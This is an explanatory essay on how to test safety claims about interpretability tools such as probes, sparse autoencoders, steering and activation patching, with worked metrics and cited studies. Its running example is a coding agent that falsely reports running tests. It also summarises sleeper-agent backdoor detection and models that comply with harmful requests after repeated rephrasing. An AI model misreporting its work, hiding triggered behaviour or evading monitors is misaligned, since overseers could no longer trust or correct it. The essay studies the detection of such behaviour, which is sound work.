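# Testing Safety Claims About Interpretability Tools Against What Models Do

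## What interpretability tools do and what is claimed for them

Interpretability research studies the numbers an AI model computes between input and output, and tries to work out what they represent and what they do. An interpretability tool is a method that reads, explains or changes these numbers. AI companies, start-ups, academics and some regulators expect such tools to make AI models safer. Testing that expectation means using a tool and measuring whether people correct more errors, find more hidden faults or make better decisions, because a tool can read a model's internals accurately without improving any of these.

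In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B, an openly available language model, "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" a probability of 0.01. In 1,000 sampled replies, it never produced "Volvo Buses", the answer in the researchers' key. The researchers had also trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal numbers whether a proposed answer is correct. Out of six answers, the probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first, "Volvo" second and "BMW" fifth.

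So the model's internal state held enough information to tell the right answer from wrong ones, even though its output was wrong. That doesn't by itself make the model safer, because someone who asks Gemma about the bus still gets BMW. The probe only scored a list of candidate answers, and the researchers had to add "Volvo Buses" to that list by hand. To help the user, somebody would have to build a further step that uses the probe's scores, perhaps to re-rank the answers or warn the user. That step may not work, or may do no better than a simpler method that doesn't use the model's internal state.

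### From input to output

A language model turns each token of its input, a word or piece of a word, into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the lists it receives and adds the result to them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes two main parts of a layer. Attention mostly moves information between positions in the text, for example from a name to a pronoun that refers to it. The other part, the multi-layer perceptron, transforms the numbers at each position separately.

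A model's activations are the numbers it computes as it processes an input, unlike its weights, which are set in training and then stay the same for every input. In Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a fairly small model, each of the 28 layers outputs 3,584 numbers per token, so a 100-token message produces about ten million activations (28 × 100 × 3,584), not counting the intermediate steps within each layer.

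After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how well that token would continue the text. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. The software then picks the most probable token or samples one according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next token.

Yes-or-no questions make the last step, from logits to reply, easy to follow. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked models whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises, allowing only YES or NO as a reply. If the software can choose only between those two tokens, the reply depends only on the output margin, the logit for YES minus the logit for NO. The reply is YES when the margin is above zero. In an invented example, a valid conclusion gets logits of 14.0 for YES and 11.0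 for NO, while an invalid one gets 12.5 and 11.5. The margins are 3.0 and 1.0, so both replies are YES even though the model scored the valid conclusion higher. The replies don't show this difference, but anyone who can see the logits can recover it without a probe.

### Six tools

A probe reads a model's activations without changing them. To build one, researchers run the model on labeled examples, record the activations at some layer, and fit a simple formula that predicts the label from those activations. Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on about 2,000 questions. For each question, they used a correct answer the model had produced and a wrong answer they had sampled from it. They tested the probe on other questions.

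Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a layman's guide, imagines a model with only three neurons, whose activations average 0.8, 0 and 0.35 when the text is about cats. These three numbers define a direction, and a new text's score is the sum of its activations, each multiplied by the matching number. A text with activations 0.7, 0.1 and 0.4 scores 0.70, and one with 0.1, 0.9 and 0 scores 0.08, so the first is more likely to be about cats. A real probe does the same with thousands of numbers, and the fitting procedure picks the direction that best separates two groups of examples.

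A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that rewrites a list of activations as a combination of "features", only a few of which should be active at a time. Researchers use SAEs because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, whereas many features respond to something a person can name. People or other models name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, and these names can be wrong. Astral Codex Ten describes a feature that researchers had taken to mean "God" but that could also respond to text with no logical connection to religion.

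Steering changes activations while the model runs. The usual form adds a chosen direction, multiplied by a strength, to the activations at one layer. In the three-neuron model, adding the cat direction at strength 2 to the activations 0.1, 0.9 and 0 gives 1.7, 0.9 and 0.7. If the direction does what its label suggests, the output should become more about cats. The direction can come from a probe, from an SAE feature, or from the difference between the average activations on two groups of inputs.

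Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another. A researcher might run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and on "The Colosseum is in", copy one layer's activations from the first run into the second, and see whether the model's answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris". If it does, that layer carries information the answer depends on.

The logit lens applies the model's own final scoring step directly to activations from a middle layer, skipping the layers in between. This produces a ranking of tokens at each layer, so a researcher can follow how an answer develops through the model. Like the probe, the logit lens is a reading tool, but it needs no training.

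Developers make a concept bottleneck model interpretable by choosing a set of named concepts in advance and training the model to route its computation through them. A person can then read and overwrite the value of each concept. In *Interpretability without actionability*, a study of clinical triage, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) used a concept bottleneck model called Steerling-8B that has 33,732 medical concepts. Barez and colleagues note that some newer designs also let unnamed information through the bottleneck. This recovers accuracy, but a person who checks the named concepts no longer sees everything that passes through.

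All six are white-box tools, which need access to the model's activations or weights, whereas black-box tools use only inputs and outputs. Whether a white-box tool reads the model's internals or changes them affects what it can show. A probe that predicts a label well shows that the information is present in the activations, but the later layers may not use it. Testing whether they do requires changing the activations and observing the output. Confirming that the information affects the output still does not establish a means of control, because an intervention that works on one task or model may fail on another.

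### Hits, misses and false alarms

Many safety tasks consist of flagging signs of danger. For example, a hospital may want software to flag patient messages that describe an emergency, and an AI company may want a monitor to flag conversations in which someone is planning an attack. Each case is either a real danger or harmless, and the system either flags it or doesn't, so there are four possible results.

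| | System flags it | System does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Real hazard | Hit | Miss |
| Harmless case | False alarm | Correct rejection |

In a hypothetical example, a tool gives each of ten patient messages a score between 0 and 1. Four messages are hazards, which score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The other six are harmless and score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. If the hospital flags everything above 0.5, it gets three hits, one miss, one false alarm and five correct rejections.

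Sensitivity is the share of real hazards that the tool flags, here three out of four, or 75%. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it leaves alone, here five out of six, or 83%. Both depend on the threshold the hospital sets. At 0.25 the tool catches all four hazards but raises two false alarms, which lowers specificity to 67%. At 0.95 the tool is useless because it flags nothing, even though its specificity is 100%.

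The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen real case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Four hazards and six harmless messages make 24 pairs. The hazards at 0.9 and 0.8 each score higher than all six harmless messages, the one at 0.6 scores higher than five, and the one at 0.3 scores higher than four. That makes 21 of 24 pairs, an AUROC of 0.875. A tool that scored at random would get 0.5 on average, and a perfect one would get 1. Gekhman and colleagues counted pairs in much the same way for the single question about the bus, which had two correct and four incorrect candidate answers, making eight pairs. The probe ordered all eight correctly, and the model's own probabilities ordered three correctly.

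The AUROC of the ten messages stays at 0.875 even when the threshold is 0.95 and the hospital catches nobody, because AUROC measures only how well the scores rank the messages. Patients are affected only by the decisions the hospital makes using the threshold.

The right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is, which cannot be determined from the scores. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026), a paper on emergency triage, points out that hospital protocols for stroke, sepsis and acute cardiac events deliberately accept false alarms to miss fewer emergencies. A language model that sorts patients also trades false alarms against missed emergencies, usually without anyone having stated what the balance should be. Its mistakes may come from recognizing emergencies poorly or from weighing the two harms wrongly, and these problems need different remedies.

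### Who says these tools make models safer

Among the laboratories, Anthropic makes the claim most directly. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) writes that "Interpretability is needed for present-day safety work". He says it is needed to understand cases of misbehaviour, to catch them during training and deployment, and to anticipate what training will do to a model. He argues partly that the alternative is getting weaker, because developers now monitor models largely by reading their outputs and the reasoning they write out before answering, and newer models can solve more problems without writing the reasoning down. That is a good reason to want white-box monitoring, but only a test of a particular white-box monitor can show whether it catches what the written reasoning leaves out.

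Some claims about interpretability tools come from companies that sell them. Goodfire, a start-up that builds interpretability software, announced $150 million in funding on 5 February 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026). Goodfire's own announcement, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, calls interpretability critical to building models that are powerful as well as "reliably steerable and safe". It also makes a narrower claim, which is much easier to check, that training informed by interpretability cut one language model's hallucinations (confident false statements) by half. Claims like these already affect who inspects the largest models. According to the commentator Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026, including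 Goodfire, which is to analyse model internals with its platform.

Academic researchers disagree about the value of interpretability, and some papers both defend and criticise it. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment, the matching of a model's goals to human ones, "cannot be fully established without interpretability", because it concerns what a model optimises for, which black-box tests may not reveal. The paper also criticises the field for having little practical effect and asks researchers to judge their work by the decisions it makes possible. Barez and colleagues go further in their survey, calling the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer "largely untested". In a November 2025 talk, *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability*, Belinkov credits interpretability with scientific insight, efficient repairs and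 the monitoring of new capabilities, but adds that the work has so far dealt with simple tasks and small models.

Regulators rely on transparency more than on any particular tool. Basu and colleagues cite draft guidance on AI-enabled medical software, issued by the US Food and Drug Administration in 2025, under which clinicians are expected to be able to recognise when a model errs. They also cite the European Union's AI Act, which requires that users of high-risk systems be able to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". They think the regulators assume in both texts that interpretability lets people correct errors. This goes well beyond the wording they cite, which is about noticing errors and which a developer might satisfy with good documentation and output checks. Still, oversight protects a patient only if somebody who notices an error can also act on it, so the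 regulators do depend on people being able to act, even where they have not written this down.

### What deployment adds

A deployed model is one that people use for real work. Research tests usually run a fixed set of questions through a fixed model. Real use differs from this in several ways that matter for a safety claim.

Tests with a single prompt may not reveal how a model behaves in real situations, according to an Anthropic paper of 13 November 2026 that Kumari reports on in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A model may refuse a harmful request at first and comply after the user has rephrased it several times or slowly changed the context. A probe trained on single questions may receive quite different activations by the tenth turn of a conversation. Activations also shift when a developer updates the model's weights, and the figures from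 the earlier test then describe only the previous version.

The failures that matter most also tend to be rare, which raises the share of a tool's alarms that are false. Suppose only one message in a thousand is a real hazard, and the tool from the ten-message example keeps its specificity of 83%. Someone would have to read about 166 false alarms for every real hazard that came in, and the tool would still miss a quarter of the hazards.

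A white-box monitor needs access to the model's internals each time it runs. Orgad and colleagues note that the most powerful models are often proprietary, so a hospital that rents one over the internet cannot attach a probe to it. Those who do have access need staff who understand model internals and specialised software. When steering changes a model's activations to correct some wrong answers, it can also make right answers wrong.

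## Turning a claim into a prediction that can fail

Developers often make claims such as "this interpretability tool gives insight into deception." No experiment could prove this wrong, because almost any result counts as insight. To test the claim, somebody has to decide what the tool is supposed to do and which result would show that it fails.

Suppose a company's coding agent, a language model that writes and runs software, sometimes reports running tests that it never ran. The company trains a probe on the agent's activations to flag these false reports. It might then make any of five claims.

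| Claim | What someone would have to observe | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The model represents X | A simple probe predicts X on new inputs, and the same kind of probe does much worse at learning random labels | The probe learns random labels about as well, or relies on something that merely accompanies X, such as length |
| The tool detects X | On new cases with known answers, sensitivity and specificity both reach a level fixed beforehand | Either one falls short on cases like those the tool will meet in use |
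| The tool changes X | The agent writes fewer false reports with the intervention than without it, or with a random change of the same size, and its other work doesn't suffer | The number doesn't fall, a random change works equally well, or other work gets worse |
| The tool helps someone find or decide something | People with the tool catch more false reports than people with the best alternative | They catch no more |
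| The tool shows that X is absent | The tool reliably finds X in models known to have it, and finds nothing in this one | X turns up in a model that the tool had cleared |

Barez and colleagues warn against concluding from low probe accuracy that a model does not encode a property, since a more expressive probe might find it. It is safer to claim that a linear probe at layer 20 can read the property, because poor accuracy would refute that claim. A single counterexample refutes a claim of absence, but no number of clean results can fully prove one.

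### One vague claim, rewritten

The company can make "gives insight into deception" testable by specifying four things before it collects any data. The population is the set of cases the claim covers, which here are reports by the current version of the agent on real tasks, with server logs to establish which tests actually ran. The outcome is the share of false reports that human reviewers catch without seeing the logs. The comparison is a separate group of reviewers who get a second language model's opinion of each report instead of the probe's score. The threshold is the smallest improvement that would make the probe worth using.

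The claim might then be that reviewers with the probe will catch at least 10 percentage points more of the false reports than reviewers with the second model's opinion, and will wrongly flag at most 2 percentage points more of the honest reports.

In a hypothetical trial, the company collects 400 false and 400 honest reports and randomly assigns half of each kind to reviewers with the probe and half to reviewers without it. The reviewers without the probe catch 120 of their 200 false reports (60%) and wrongly flag 10 of their 200 honest ones (5%). If the reviewers with the probe catch 128 (64%), the claim fails, even if the probe's scores rank the reports well. If they catch 146 (73%) and wrongly flag 13 (6.5%), it passes. With groups of this size, chance typically shifts the difference between the two catch rates by about 5 points, so a threshold of 3 points would require many more reports.

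Without a threshold, the company could call the four-point gain encouraging, or highlight the kind of task where the gain was larger. Barez and colleagues list such cherry-picking among the field's main problems. They also admit that thresholds for success may lack a theoretical basis. That's true of the 10-point threshold here, but the company can at least justify it by the consequences of missing a false report, and can't change it after seeing the result.

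The rewritten claim is narrower than a claim about deception. An agent may mistakenly report that it ran a test, and the logs show only that the report is false, not that the agent meant to mislead. To make a claim about intent, the company needs a set of cases in which it knows why the model gave a false report.

### Information a model holds and information it uses

A probe can be accurate because of what the probe itself has learned. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes on the activations of ELMo, an early language model, to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags each word had. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those tags. Because the tags were random, a probe could learn them only by memorising which word had which tag.

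A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones, while a linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity. It was 4.5 points for the larger probe and 26.0 for the linear one. The probes were almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the larger one could have achieved most of its accuracy by memorising words. Selectivity also changed which layer of ELMo looked best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

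Selectivity depends on which control task researchers choose. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that Hewitt and Liang's control task always gives a word like "love" the same random tag, whereas in English it can be a noun or a verb. The best possible probe for the control task therefore only memorises each word's tag, and the task hardly resembles real language.

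A control can also test whether a probe relies on a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well by recognising the position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. In the main analysis, all 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in another, so position alone does not explain their scores.

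Even a selective probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. Barez and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Belinkov, point out that the information may be left over from a previous step. Researchers can test for use with amnesic probing, in which they subtract the part of the activations that lies along the probe's direction and see whether the output changes. If the output changes, the model probably used the information, unless the subtraction damaged something else. The model may have used the information even if the output stays the same, because it can hold a second copy elsewhere.

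A detector can work even if the model doesn't use the detected information. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and others on "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears, such as a prompt giving the year as 2024. The researchers computed a direction from pairs of short exchanges, for example one in which the model answers "yes" to "Are you doing something dangerous?" and one in which it answers "no". This direction separated triggered from normal inputs with an AUROC above 0.99, although the exchanges contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. It could serve as an alarm whether or not later layers use it. The result supports only a claim about detection, and only in models that researchers had trained to misbehave. Barez and colleagues list judging a model's safety from probing results as an inappropriate use of probes.

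### Finding a fact and changing it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested the intuitive claim that knowing where a model stores a fact should help people change it. The researchers located facts in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. In their illustration, a model that reads "The Space Needle is in the city of" gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the building's name lowers this to 0.001. The researchers then restore the original activations at a few neighbouring layers and leave the noise in place. If that brought the probability back to 0.5, those layers would have recovered 54% of the loss ((0.5 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001)), and people would naturally conclude that they store the fact.

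Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in this way. They also used ROME, a method that rewrites weights in a single layer, to replace each fact with a false one at nine layers. If tracing showed where to edit, the edits should have worked best at the layers where tracing had found the fact. At layer 6, where people normally apply ROME to this model, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

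The result means that an editor would gain almost nothing by tracing a fact before choosing where to edit it. It doesn't show that tracing is wrong about where facts are. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues also changed the editing task to see whether tracing would then predict success. It did to some extent in the version closest to tracing, where the edit had to bring back the true answer while the noise was present. Even then, editors would have done better to ignore tracing and always pick an early-to-middle layer.

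### Control without a correct explanation

A successful intervention can also rest on a wrong explanation. For example, a layer might have two activations. The first differs between prompts A and B, but nothing later in the model uses it. Later layers use the second, but it is zero on both prompts. Prompt A gives (1, 0) and prompt B gives (−1, 0).

A researcher patches from A into B along the diagonal by adding the same amount to both of B's numbers until their sum matches A's. Adding 1 to each gives (0, 1). The activation that later layers read rises from 0 to 1, a value that neither prompt produces, and the output changes. The patch has switched on a dormant pathway, one that the model does not use on either prompt, but the researcher may wrongly conclude that the model stores the difference between A and B along the diagonal.

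*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) reports a real case in GPT-2 Small. Given an unfinished sentence in which Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands over some milk, the model fills in Mary as the recipient. The researchers searched one multi-layer perceptron for a direction along which a patch would make the model act as if the two names had swapped places. Patching the best direction cut the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7% on average. When they removed the part of that direction that has no effect on later layers, the cut shrank to 13.5%. When they patched all of the perceptron's activations, the preference rose by 8%. If the perceptron had passed the order of the names to later layers, patching all of it should have reduced the preference at least as much as patching one direction.

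The same checks gave different results for a direction in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its result. Patching this direction cut the preference by 140.7%, so on average the model preferred the wrong name. The cut was still 127.5% without the unread part and 123.6% when the researchers patched the whole stream. So patching can find a direction that the model uses, but a change in the output isn't enough to tell such a direction from an illusory one.

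Makelov and colleagues found the illusion again when they changed which facts a larger model, GPT-2 XL, recalled. They also proved that such a patch is equivalent to a weight edit like those ROME makes. This may explain Hase and colleagues' result, since an edit could work by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that doesn't store the fact.

If the coding company claims only that steering reduces false reports, it can ignore whether the steering works through a dormant pathway. The pathway matters if the company claims to have found how the agent deceives, or if it expects the steering to work on tasks it hasn't tested. Makelov and colleagues suggest that the illusion is strongest when researchers fit the direction to a small dataset.

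### Grading the explanation or grading the result

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) wrote that "the evaluation should match the claimed contribution" and distinguished three kinds of evaluation. Application-grounded evaluation measures success at the real task, usually with the people who do it. Human-grounded evaluation gives people a simpler task. *Explain To Decide* (2023) gives the example of predicting a model's output from an explanation. Functionally grounded evaluation uses a formal measure instead of people.

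The trial with the reviewers is application-grounded, while a probe's selectivity is a functional measure. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) reports that application-grounded tests are rare in research on language models because they take a long time and each applies to only one use.

Orgad and colleagues built on this idea in May 2026 with a standard they call actionability. Interpretability work is actionable if it leads people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, in pursuit of a goal outside interpretability itself. They rate work on concreteness, which is how exactly it specifies the action, and validation, which is how well someone has tested whether the action helps. The claim "Could inform safety research" scores low on both. The instruction "Show reviewers the layer-20 probe score for every report" is concrete, but it has no validation until the company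 runs the trial.

Their checklist for researchers has six steps:

1. Name a specific problem.
2. Name the people who will act on the findings.
3. Say what those people should do.
4. Do it and measure the effect.
5. Use large models and realistic data.
6. Judge the work by whether it beats standard methods such as prompting or fine-tuning, holds up in other settings, leaves unrelated abilities intact, and gives its audience explanations they can use.

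A researcher could follow every step and still decide afterwards what counts as success, because the checklist doesn't ask for a threshold in advance.

The requirement that people would not otherwise have made the decision is hard to meet. Orgad and colleagues count ROME among the work that is both concrete and validated, and credit its success to the insight that multi-layer perceptrons store facts in a form that people can edit. That insight may well have helped ROME's designers, but they also used tracing to choose which layer to edit, and Hase and colleagues found that almost any other layer would have worked. So a tool can work even if one of the insights behind it contributed very little. To find out whether an insight helped, researchers have to compare the tool with a version that doesn't use it.

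The framework that Barez and colleagues published in November 2026 mostly grades the explanation. It has five dimensions:

- Attribution faithfulness: do the parts of the model that the explanation ranks as important really have the largest effects on the output?
- Completeness: how much of the behaviour does the explanation account for?
- Stability: do researchers get the same explanation with another random seed or a reworded prompt?
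- Causal validity: does the behaviour disappear when researchers disable those parts, survive when only those parts are active, and change without affecting other behaviours?
- Human interpretability: can people understand the explanation and use it?

Causal validity includes a necessity score, the fraction of a model's task score that is lost when researchers disable the parts being tested. If the score falls from 80% to 20%, necessity is 1 − 20/80, or 0.75. Human interpretability includes an outcome measure called "debugging utility", the chance that people fix an error with the explanation minus the chance that they fix it without it. If they fix 45% of errors with the explanation and 40% without it, debugging utility is 0.05.

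A safety claim needs validation in the sense of Orgad and colleagues. An explanation can be faithful, complete, stable and causally valid without helping reviewers, who may still benefit from a probe that nobody can explain. These four dimensions become necessary when the claim depends on the explanation being right. If the company says that its agent contains no mechanism for deception, completeness matters a great deal, because the explanation may have left that mechanism out. If the company expects an intervention to work on tasks it can't test, it must rely mainly on causal validity and stability.

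### Understanding before use

Not everyone wants to judge interpretability by its uses. According to Orgad and colleagues, David Bau's December 2025 essay "In defense of curiosity" argues that researchers should follow their curiosity because nobody yet knows which techniques will turn out to be useful.

Their own examples support him. In 2021 and 2022, researchers described induction heads, parts of a model that continue a pattern seen earlier in the text. Orgad and colleagues say this work directly influenced the design of Mamba, a new type of language model, in 2024. If reviewers had demanded a practical benefit in 2021, the researchers would have had none to show.

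Orgad and colleagues reply that they don't disagree. They want the field to keep track of what its findings make possible, and they accept that exploratory work may have no immediate use. Bau's argument is a good reason to fund and publish research that hasn't helped anyone yet, but it doesn't support a claim that a tool makes a model safer now. If a hospital relies on such a claim, research that becomes useful in three years doesn't help the patients it has today. Researchers can avoid the conflict by publishing what they find about how a model works and making no safety claim until someone has tested it.

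### What European law asks for

Orgad and colleagues write that the EU's AI Act makes explainability mandatory for high-risk systems, and cite Article 86, on the right to an explanation of individual decisions. That right doesn't require the explanation to have any effect, so a company could satisfy it with an accurate explanation that doesn't help the person spot a mistake.

The Act's wording on human oversight, which Basu and colleagues quote, comes closer to requiring an effect, because people must be able to detect anomalies and unexpected performance. But the quoted words don't specify how many anomalies people must detect, or require a comparison with people who lack the tool. If the coding company says that its probe gives reviewers this ability, it is claiming that the tool helps someone find something, and it would need a trial like the one above to support that.

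Regulators may also want assurance that a model has no dangerous mechanisms. Orgad and colleagues consider it a largely open question whether interpretability can support such a claim, even for models with public weights.

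## Choosing outcome metrics

The coding company's probe only adds a score to each report, so the agent's work stays the same. Steering changes what a model writes, so anyone testing it has to count both the answers it fixes and the answers it spoils, then decide how many spoiled answers to accept for each one fixed.

### Corrections and disruptions

In an invented example, a hospital uses a language model to flag emergencies in 1,000 patient messages, 60 of which describe real hazards. The model catches 30 hazards and raises 94 false alarms. The hospital then steers the model towards being more alert to danger and reruns it on the same messages. The steered model catches 12 hazards it had missed, misses 3 it had caught, and raises 47 more false alarms.

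The correction rate is the share of the original misses that steering turns into detections, here 12 out of 30, or 40%. The disruption rate is the share of the original detections that steering turns into misses, here 3 out of 30, or 10%. Sensitivity rose from 50% to 65%, a gain of 15 points, so subtracting the disruption rate from the correction rate, which gives 30 points, overstates the improvement.

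The subtraction fails because the first rate is a share of the misses and the second is a share of the detections. Sensitivity is a share of all the hazards. Before steering it equals the original detections divided by all hazards. Afterwards the number of detections has gone up by the misses corrected and down by the detections lost, so

change in sensitivity = (misses corrected − detections lost) / all hazards = (12 − 3) / 60 = 15 points.

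To get the same result from the two rates, the hospital must weight each by its group's size. If *s* is the original sensitivity, the change in sensitivity is the correction rate times (1 − *s*), minus the disruption rate times *s*, which here is 0.40 × 0.5 − 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.15.

Subtracting the disruption rate from the correction rate can even get the direction of the effect wrong. Suppose a better model catches 54 of the 60 hazards, and steering corrects 2 of its 6 misses (33%) but loses 6 of its 54 detections (11%). The difference in rates favours steering by 22 points, but the model now catches only 50 hazards. At a sensitivity of 90%, the correction rate must be nine times the disruption rate to keep the number of detections the same. Basu and colleagues published a table that subtracts the rates this way, giving a net change of −33.2 percentage points for an intervention that lowered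 sensitivity by 6.1 points.

Both rates also exclude harmless messages, so a model that flagged everything would have a correction rate of 100% and a disruption rate of zero. The hospital therefore also needs to measure false alarms and precision, the share of flagged messages that are real hazards.

| | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards caught | 30 of 60 | 39 of 60 |
| False alarms | 94 of 940 | 141 of 940 |
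| Sensitivity | 50% | 65% |
| Specificity | 90% | 85% |
| Precision | 24% | 22% |

### What the mistakes cost

With steering, the hospital catches nine more hazards but handles 47 more false alarms. Whether that's a good trade depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a missed hazard does as much harm as ten false alarms, catching nine more is equivalent to avoiding 90 false alarms, so steering is worth having. If a missed hazard is only three times as harmful as a false alarm, the benefit is equivalent to avoiding 27 false alarms, which is less than the 47 that steering adds. Steering breaks even when a missed hazard is 47/9, or about 5.2, times as harmful as a false alarm.

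The hospital should choose this ratio before it sees the results, for the same reason that the coding company fixed its threshold in advance. If its staff can't agree on a ratio, they can publish the break-even point and let readers apply their own ratios.

A single ratio treats all hazards as equally serious. Suppose the 12 corrected misses were patients about to run out of routine tablets, and missing one is as bad as 4 false alarms. The 3 lost detections were heart attacks, and missing one is as bad as 100 false alarms. Steering then gains 48 and loses 300, not counting the extra false alarms. If the 12 had been heart attacks and the 3 had been prescriptions, steering would have gained 1,200 and lost 12, with the same sensitivity, specificity and precision. Evaluators should therefore grade each hazard for severity before the test, and report corrections and losses for each grade.

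### Comparing a score with a decision

Researchers often want to know how much better a probe detects something than the model's own replies do. Suppose the hospital trains a probe on its model's activations and gets an AUROC of 0.95, while the model's replies have a sensitivity of 50%. The hospital might conclude that there is a 45-point gap between what the activations encode and what the replies report. Basu and colleagues calculate a 53-point gap this way.

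The two numbers can't be subtracted, because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, whereas sensitivity does and ignores harmless messages. A tool that flags every message has a sensitivity of 100% and an AUROC of 0.5. The same subtraction would make its ranking 50 points worse than its decisions, which is meaningless.

The hospital could instead calculate an AUROC for the replies. In a random pair of one hazard and one harmless message, the model flags only the hazard 45% of the time (0.5 × 0.9). It treats both messages alike 50% of the time, and these ties count half. The AUROC is therefore 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70, which is 0.25 below the probe's. This comparison is valid, but it puts the replies at a disadvantage because a yes or no discards any difference in the model's confidence.

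For a decision about patients, comparing the two at the same false-alarm rate is more useful. The replies raise false alarms on 10% of harmless messages, so the hospital sets the probe's threshold to flag 10% of them too. It uses separate messages to set the threshold, because tuning it on the test messages would make the probe look better than it is. If the probe then catches 51 of the 60 hazards, its sensitivity is 85%, and the gap is 35 points. If the hospital can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of messages, it has to compare them at that rate instead of relying on AUROC, because two probes with the same AUROC can have very different sensitivities at 1%.

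Steering needs the same check. The steered model flags 15% of harmless messages instead of 10%, and almost any detector catches more hazards if people accept more false alarms. If the hospital can get a graded score from the unsteered model, it can lower the threshold until that model also flags 15% of harmless messages. If the unsteered model then also catches 39 hazards, steering has had the same effect as lowering the threshold.

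### Damage outside the target

Hits and false alarms measure performance only on the task the hospital wants to improve. Steering might also garble the model's advice or make the model worse at calculating doses. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) introduced two metrics for this problem. The intervention success rate is how often the output shows the intended change. The coherence-intervention trade-off compares that rate with the quality of the text, meaning its grammar, consistency and relevance to the prompt.

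One study steered four models of up to eight billion parameters towards ten simple topics, such as yoga, coffee and San Francisco. It used 210 open-ended prompts, chosen so that a sensible answer could mention any of the topics. An output counted as a success if it contained the topic word. Used alone, this measure can count nonsense as success. At high steering strength, one model named "Yoga, Yoga, Yoga" as its favourite song and kept repeating the word. When coherence had to stay within one point of normal, the best two methods, the logit lens and a trained variant of it, succeeded about 50% and 60% of the time. Asking the model to talk about the topic gave a better combination of success and coherence than any of the interpretability methods.

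The success measure also has to match the claim. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, steered four models on seven behaviours and measured the effect with two-option questions. The average gain was almost the same on new questions (0.124) as on those used to choose the settings (0.125). The effect on free text was less predictable. On a scale from 0 to 4, sycophancy, or flattering agreement with the user, scored 2.29 without steering, 1.35 when steered down and 2.77 when steered up. Hallucination scored 1.86 without steering and about 2.08 when steered in either direction. A developer who saw only the two-option results might therefore have claimed that steering reduced hallucination, when it slightly increased hallucination in free text.

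Fluent text can still contain worse answers. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that picks SAE features to change based on a plain-language request, such as to be funny. They combined 14 requests with 171 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The smaller of their two Llama models answered 64% correctly with no request, 66% with the request in the prompt, and 46% with Auto Steer. The larger one scored 86%, 87% and 73%. Auto Steer changed behaviour more than prompting, by 0.36 points on the smaller model and 0.46 on the larger, but on the smaller model coherence fell from 4.6 to 2.2 on a five-point scale. The researchers marked replies wrong if they lacked an answer in the required format, so part of the drop in accuracy may reflect garbled replies rather than lost knowledge, though the distinction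 matters little to a user who needs the answer.

Such losses vary widely with the method and the behaviour being steered. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), coherence was 49.3 under steering and about 88 under prompting. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) presents a method that keeps over 95% of the steering effect while losing less than 10% of utility. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a method that largely preserved a 70-billion-parameter model's capabilities when steering towards compassion, but lowered its MMLU score by 16 points when steering towards honesty. The method is meant to act only when activations fall on the wrong side of a boundary, but for honesty, neutral text fell on the wrong side too. Preserved capabilities when steering one behaviour are therefore weak evidence that the method will preserve them when steering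 another.

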